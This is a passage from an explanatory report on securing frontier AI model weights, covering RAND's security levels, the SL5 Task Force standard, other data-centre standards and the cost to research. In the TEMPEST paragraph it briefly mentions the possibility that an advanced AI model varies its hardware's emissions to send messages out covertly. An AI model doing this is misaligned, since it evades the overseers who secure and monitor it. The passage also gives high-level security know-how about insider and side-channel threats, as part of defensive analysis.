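| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Add guards and electronic systems, log all access, ban devices near the weights | Smuggled phones, memory sticks and hidden radios |
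| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Guard far more heavily, supervise everyone, inspect devices rigorously, disable most communication in hardware | Recruited insiders, altered equipment and raids |

RAND doesn't tie each measure to a particular attack, so the last column is an inference from how the attacks work.

SL1 requires little because a large cloud provider already has guards. The purpose changes most at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2 but leaves them out of that level's threat model. A bribed cleaner with a valid badge can therefore get past everything SL2 requires. The sweeps at SL3 may find a device he leaves behind, the device ban at SL4 should keep it out of the room, and SL5 requires someone to watch him the whole time.

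OC4 and OC5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. According to RAND, the leading agencies can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful that the most capable states treat as priorities. A site at SL4 might keep attackers out for years and then be breached because a government made it a higher priority. RAND is also more cautious about SL5, saying that a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

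RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because capable attackers will know of weaknesses that the defenders don't. The layers needn't all be physical. If each layer stops nine attackers in ten and the layers fail independently, one attacker in 100 gets past two layers, one in 10,000 past four and one in 100 million past eight. The last figure isn't credible for a real site, because a single failure, such as corruption in the security team, could defeat every layer at once. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, about one attacker in 1,000 gets past eight layers, almost as many as get past four.

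RAND offers these lists as rough minimums, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its overview of the levels doesn't specify how quickly guards must respond or how long a door must hold, and Sandia's method requires both figures. RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A developer with SL4 software and SL2 doors has only SL2 protection against an attacker who tries to get in through the doors. The scheme also omits stand-off attacks, so even a site at SL5 may have no protection against a drone.

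### A building that meets the SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that engineers can build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March as a preliminary version 0.1, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is an overlay, or list of additions and changes, to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the American standards institute NIST. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff vetting because these take years to plan, and leaves most other controls to later versions.

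The standard divides a site into Red Zones, where people or machines can reach protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Most of the construction rules for Red Zones come from ICD 705, the directive for rooms in which American intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous shell, soundproofed enough to prevent eavesdropping. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not leave gaps in the shell. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open and must be shielded against light and radio signals.

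Everyone enters and leaves a Red Zone through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, more than one identity check, and sensors that detect a second person. Vestibules at the exits give guards more time to catch a thief carrying a drive. Intrusion sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the space inside.

Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room, and within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers before they leave. Staff can't lock a running cluster in a container, so the five-minute limit presumably applies to a data hall. That limit is much shorter than the 20 minutes reported for Y-12, but whether it is short enough depends on the barriers. In the invented data centre with the stronger cage, responders took 200 seconds and the probability of interruption was 0.9. If they took the full five minutes,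 only an alarm at the fence would leave enough time, and the probability would fall to 0.5. At 15 minutes it would be zero. To restore it to 0.9 with a five-minute response, the operator would have to add more than a minute of delay behind the building door.

Part of the standard deals with side-channel attacks by people who never enter the room. Governments use the name TEMPEST for the study and prevention of leaks through a machine's emissions. A Red Zone needs radio shielding, power equipment that stops anyone reading the machines' activity from the supply line, and wired connections only. The racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether racks need that much. They also suggest that an advanced AI model might vary its machine's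 emissions to send messages out.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. One of them would have to stay with any visiting repair technician and log the technician's work. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees before holidays and illness. Four such rooms would need at least 34. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, and the two-person rule alone could use up that number if the people watching the rooms count as having access.

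All staff fill in a private version of the questionnaire that the American government uses for security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Even at the highest level, if a foreign agency recruited an employee at a random time, the next check would be six and a half months away on average, so the standard adds continuous monitoring between checks.

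The systems that use the weights directly sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network that may not extend beyond one facility. Its connections limit how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives. This closes one route for theft, but approved drives will sometimes pass through the doors, so guards need a reliable way to tell them from stolen ones. At least two people have to authorise critical operations involving the weights. If the site also gives guards the serial number of each approved drive, a lone insider can't get a drive out just by claiming it is approved.

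Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. They also let a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the building, and ask whether that is worth much compared with a government inspection. The question is fair because the certifying officer's employer may want to open the site quickly.

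### What other standards leave out

Most data centres follow standards written for ordinary companies. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares widely used standards with the needs of a single-owner site that trains frontier models. It covers several NIST publications, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the auditing framework SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. It concludes that these standards work well in the environments they were designed for, but that none of them was designed for AI training.

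Some of the gaps concern physical access. Outside classified sites, these standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic leaks. They also don't adequately cover who may reach or alter checkpoints, or the equipment administrators use to control servers, including the small management computer built into each server. An intruder who gained control of that equipment could affect a whole cluster from one place.

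The monitoring tools that companies normally use to detect intrusions may not keep up with the traffic between accelerators. Shutting down a cluster to investigate an alarm also wastes expensive computing time, so an operator may hesitate over an alarm that it would investigate at once in an office.

FAI says that developers either treat an AI site like any other data centre or improvise their own controls. A certificate under one of these standards is therefore weak evidence that a site could withstand a foreign intelligence service, although it shows that somebody checked the basics. FAI recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay for AI, the same general approach that Thiergart and colleagues took a month later. Its analysis doesn't cover shared buildings or sites that only run finished models, so a developer that rents a cage should apply it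 carefully.

Guo and Tomlinson's SP 800-239, a NIST draft published on 27 July 2026, covers the computing environment but not the perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain or the staff. An operator could therefore follow the draft exactly and still leave a loading dock unguarded. NIST plans to cover the omitted areas in a related project. The draft was open for comment until 25 September, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

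The draft is voluntary for private companies, but contracts may come to require it. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, an alert published on Mondaq, that the American government already requires contractors to apply SP 800-53, and expects the new guidance to influence contracts in the same way. Where several companies share a building, the draft divides responsibility among the operator, the tenants and the owners of the models, but places more of the obligations on the operator. A developer that rents space should still agree with the operator in writing who responds to each alarm.

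ETSI, a European standards body, issued a similar specification for AI computing platforms in June 2026. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes rules for isolating customers who share accelerators, protecting logs and encrypting models so that only particular hardware can decrypt them. The specification also prohibits remote access to accounts with full control over a machine. This blocks one kind of hacking, but administrators who need such an account presumably have to be on site, which makes it more important to control who enters the room.

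The Security Industry Association's 12 principles of July 2026 cover buildings, but set no levels and give no measurements, such as how thick a wall should be. The association recommends choosing a location that suits the site's threats and neighbours, and putting extra protection where a formal assessment finds the greatest risk. It calls the principles a foundation for more detailed advice, which it has not yet published.

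The association's principle of using fewer systems and fewer suppliers conflicts with the SL5 standard. The association reasons that each additional product needs maintenance and could introduce flaws. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different equipment. A site gains little from using five brands of camera, but two locks in a row from the same manufacturer may share a defect that opens both.

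### What is known about developers' levels

A developer could describe its security with a single number from RAND's scale, but outsiders would have trouble checking it. Different sites may be at different levels, so a useful statement would list the sites and models it covers and who tested them.

In 2024, many of RAND's experts understood that companies had already adopted many of the measures on its list, especially at the lower levels. Several developers had also published policies promising stronger security as their models became more capable. These policies often named the attackers a model should withstand, but RAND found that they did not yet include concrete plans for the measures. A customer who reads that a model should withstand criminal gangs therefore learns the company's goal but very little about how it controls physical access.

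According to the SL5 Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5, the top of the scale. On the present path, developers will probably not reach it before AI systems can automate AI research, according to the same page. The task force includes decision-makers at AI companies, so it should know roughly where they stand, but it also exists to promote SL5 and has a reason to stress the shortfall.

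In their acknowledgements, Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for their contributions. They note that being listed doesn't mean endorsing everything in the standard, so the acknowledgement is not evidence that either company has adopted the standard or promised to.

### Upgrading a finished building

Thiergart and colleagues say that the measures in their standard cannot be retrofitted at short notice. This is clearly true of some measures. A continuous shell is much easier to build around an empty room than around working racks, and security features must be part of an accelerator's design before the factory makes the chip.

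Operators can take other measures at an old site without a new building. They can hire guards, log visitors, sweep for devices and run mock break-ins, which covers the physical side of SL3. RAND says that SL4 may require changes to how data centres are set up, and that SL5 means rethinking how companies build them. Retrofitting therefore seems to reach its limit around SL4. A developer whose current halls can't go further might do better to move the most valuable weights to a new building than to rebuild every old one.

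The task force proposes that developers build the slow parts of SL5 now, so that they could activate it within three to six months of deciding to. This spares them the daily inconvenience until they need the protection. However, the weights remain less protected during those months, and a state that expects the change has a strong reason to attack before it is complete. A developer would have to decide well before its model became valuable enough to justify a billion-dollar operation, and it may recognise that moment too late.

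Late activation also can't undo what happened during construction, so supervision of the builders has to start when the foundations are laid, even if the stricter rules for staff come later.

RAND generally advises organisations to put one level properly in place before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it tells organisations that need to climb several levels within a few years to start on the slow measures at the same time. A developer preparing for SL5 at a site with an unreliable visitor log can follow both pieces of advice by reserving space and ordering suitable hardware while it fixes the log.

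### Help from the state

RAND's 2024 report says that reaching SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies. The most serious difficulty is vetting staff. A company can question applicants about their past and check the sources the law allows, but it has no intelligence service to tell it that a referee works for a foreign government. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, and say that it may not be enough. They suggest classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers.

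The law also limits how closely a company may monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues question whether the monitoring they describe is feasible in California and Illinois, and don't yet know how to screen foreign citizens and employees in offices abroad to the same standard. If a developer can't vet a foreign researcher properly, it has to either deny that person access to the weights or accept a weaker check.

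Government help would not make vetting fully reliable, since Ana Montes passed US government vetting and still spied for Cuba. Because vetting is imperfect, the task force would give nobody enough power to steal the weights alone, and a company can introduce a two-person rule without anyone's permission. Government help is therefore desirable for vetting but less important for the design of the site.

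RAND's 2026 claim that companies could already build SL5 inference centres can be reconciled with its 2024 report, which doubted that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state with off-the-shelf products. The new design restricts the internet connection and uses mathematical proofs to check its most critical components. It therefore avoids the hardest part of the problem for sites that run finished models, but it doesn't settle how to protect the sites that train them or remove the need to vet staff.

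Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 doubted the idea of SL5, either because they thought no system could ever significantly obstruct a top-priority state operation or because they thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker. No public test could settle this, because states don't announce which sites they failed to breach. Even if the first group is right, SL5 could still be useful. If the most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, a site that can't be breached any other way is protected against all their routine work.

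### The cost to research

RAND found that experts disagreed most about measures that would slow work down, with a wide range of estimates of how costly, useful or necessary these were. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people have access to them, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND recommends copy-resistant software from SL3 upwards. This software could let a developer limit direct access to a small group without stopping everyone else's work. The people who build and repair the system would still need more access than the software allows.

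Thiergart and colleagues take the idea further by barring anyone from writing and running code interactively inside a weight enclave and requiring every program to be tested and digitally signed before it enters. Outside the enclave but still on the isolated network, researchers and AI models can try out unreviewed code in confined environments, so early experiments can move quickly. But training, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings all need direct access to the weights, so the enclave's rules would delay some of the most important research.

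Even outside the enclave, researchers would have no internet connection. Data from outside must be held in a separate area for screening, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect material made to corrupt a model. Requiring an enclave to stay within one facility could also prevent training a model across several sites, because daily exchanges between them might have to travel by courier. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether this restriction is necessary and have asked for evidence on whether encrypted links between sites could be safe enough.

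RAND's SL5 would also slow maintenance, because it puts security ahead of keeping a system running. Engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. If ten such faults a year each took two extra days to repair, the system would be unavailable for 20 more days, or about 5 per cent of the year. These figures are hypothetical, but a developer can estimate its own from past repairs before committing to SL5.

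Thiergart and colleagues expect the balance to change once AI systems can do most AI research. A developer would then earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so cutting the model off from customers would cost less. A stolen copy would also be worth more, because the thief could use it to build the next model. That is a good reason to prepare, but a developer that still depends on customers has to fund the preparation from sales that SL5 would restrict.
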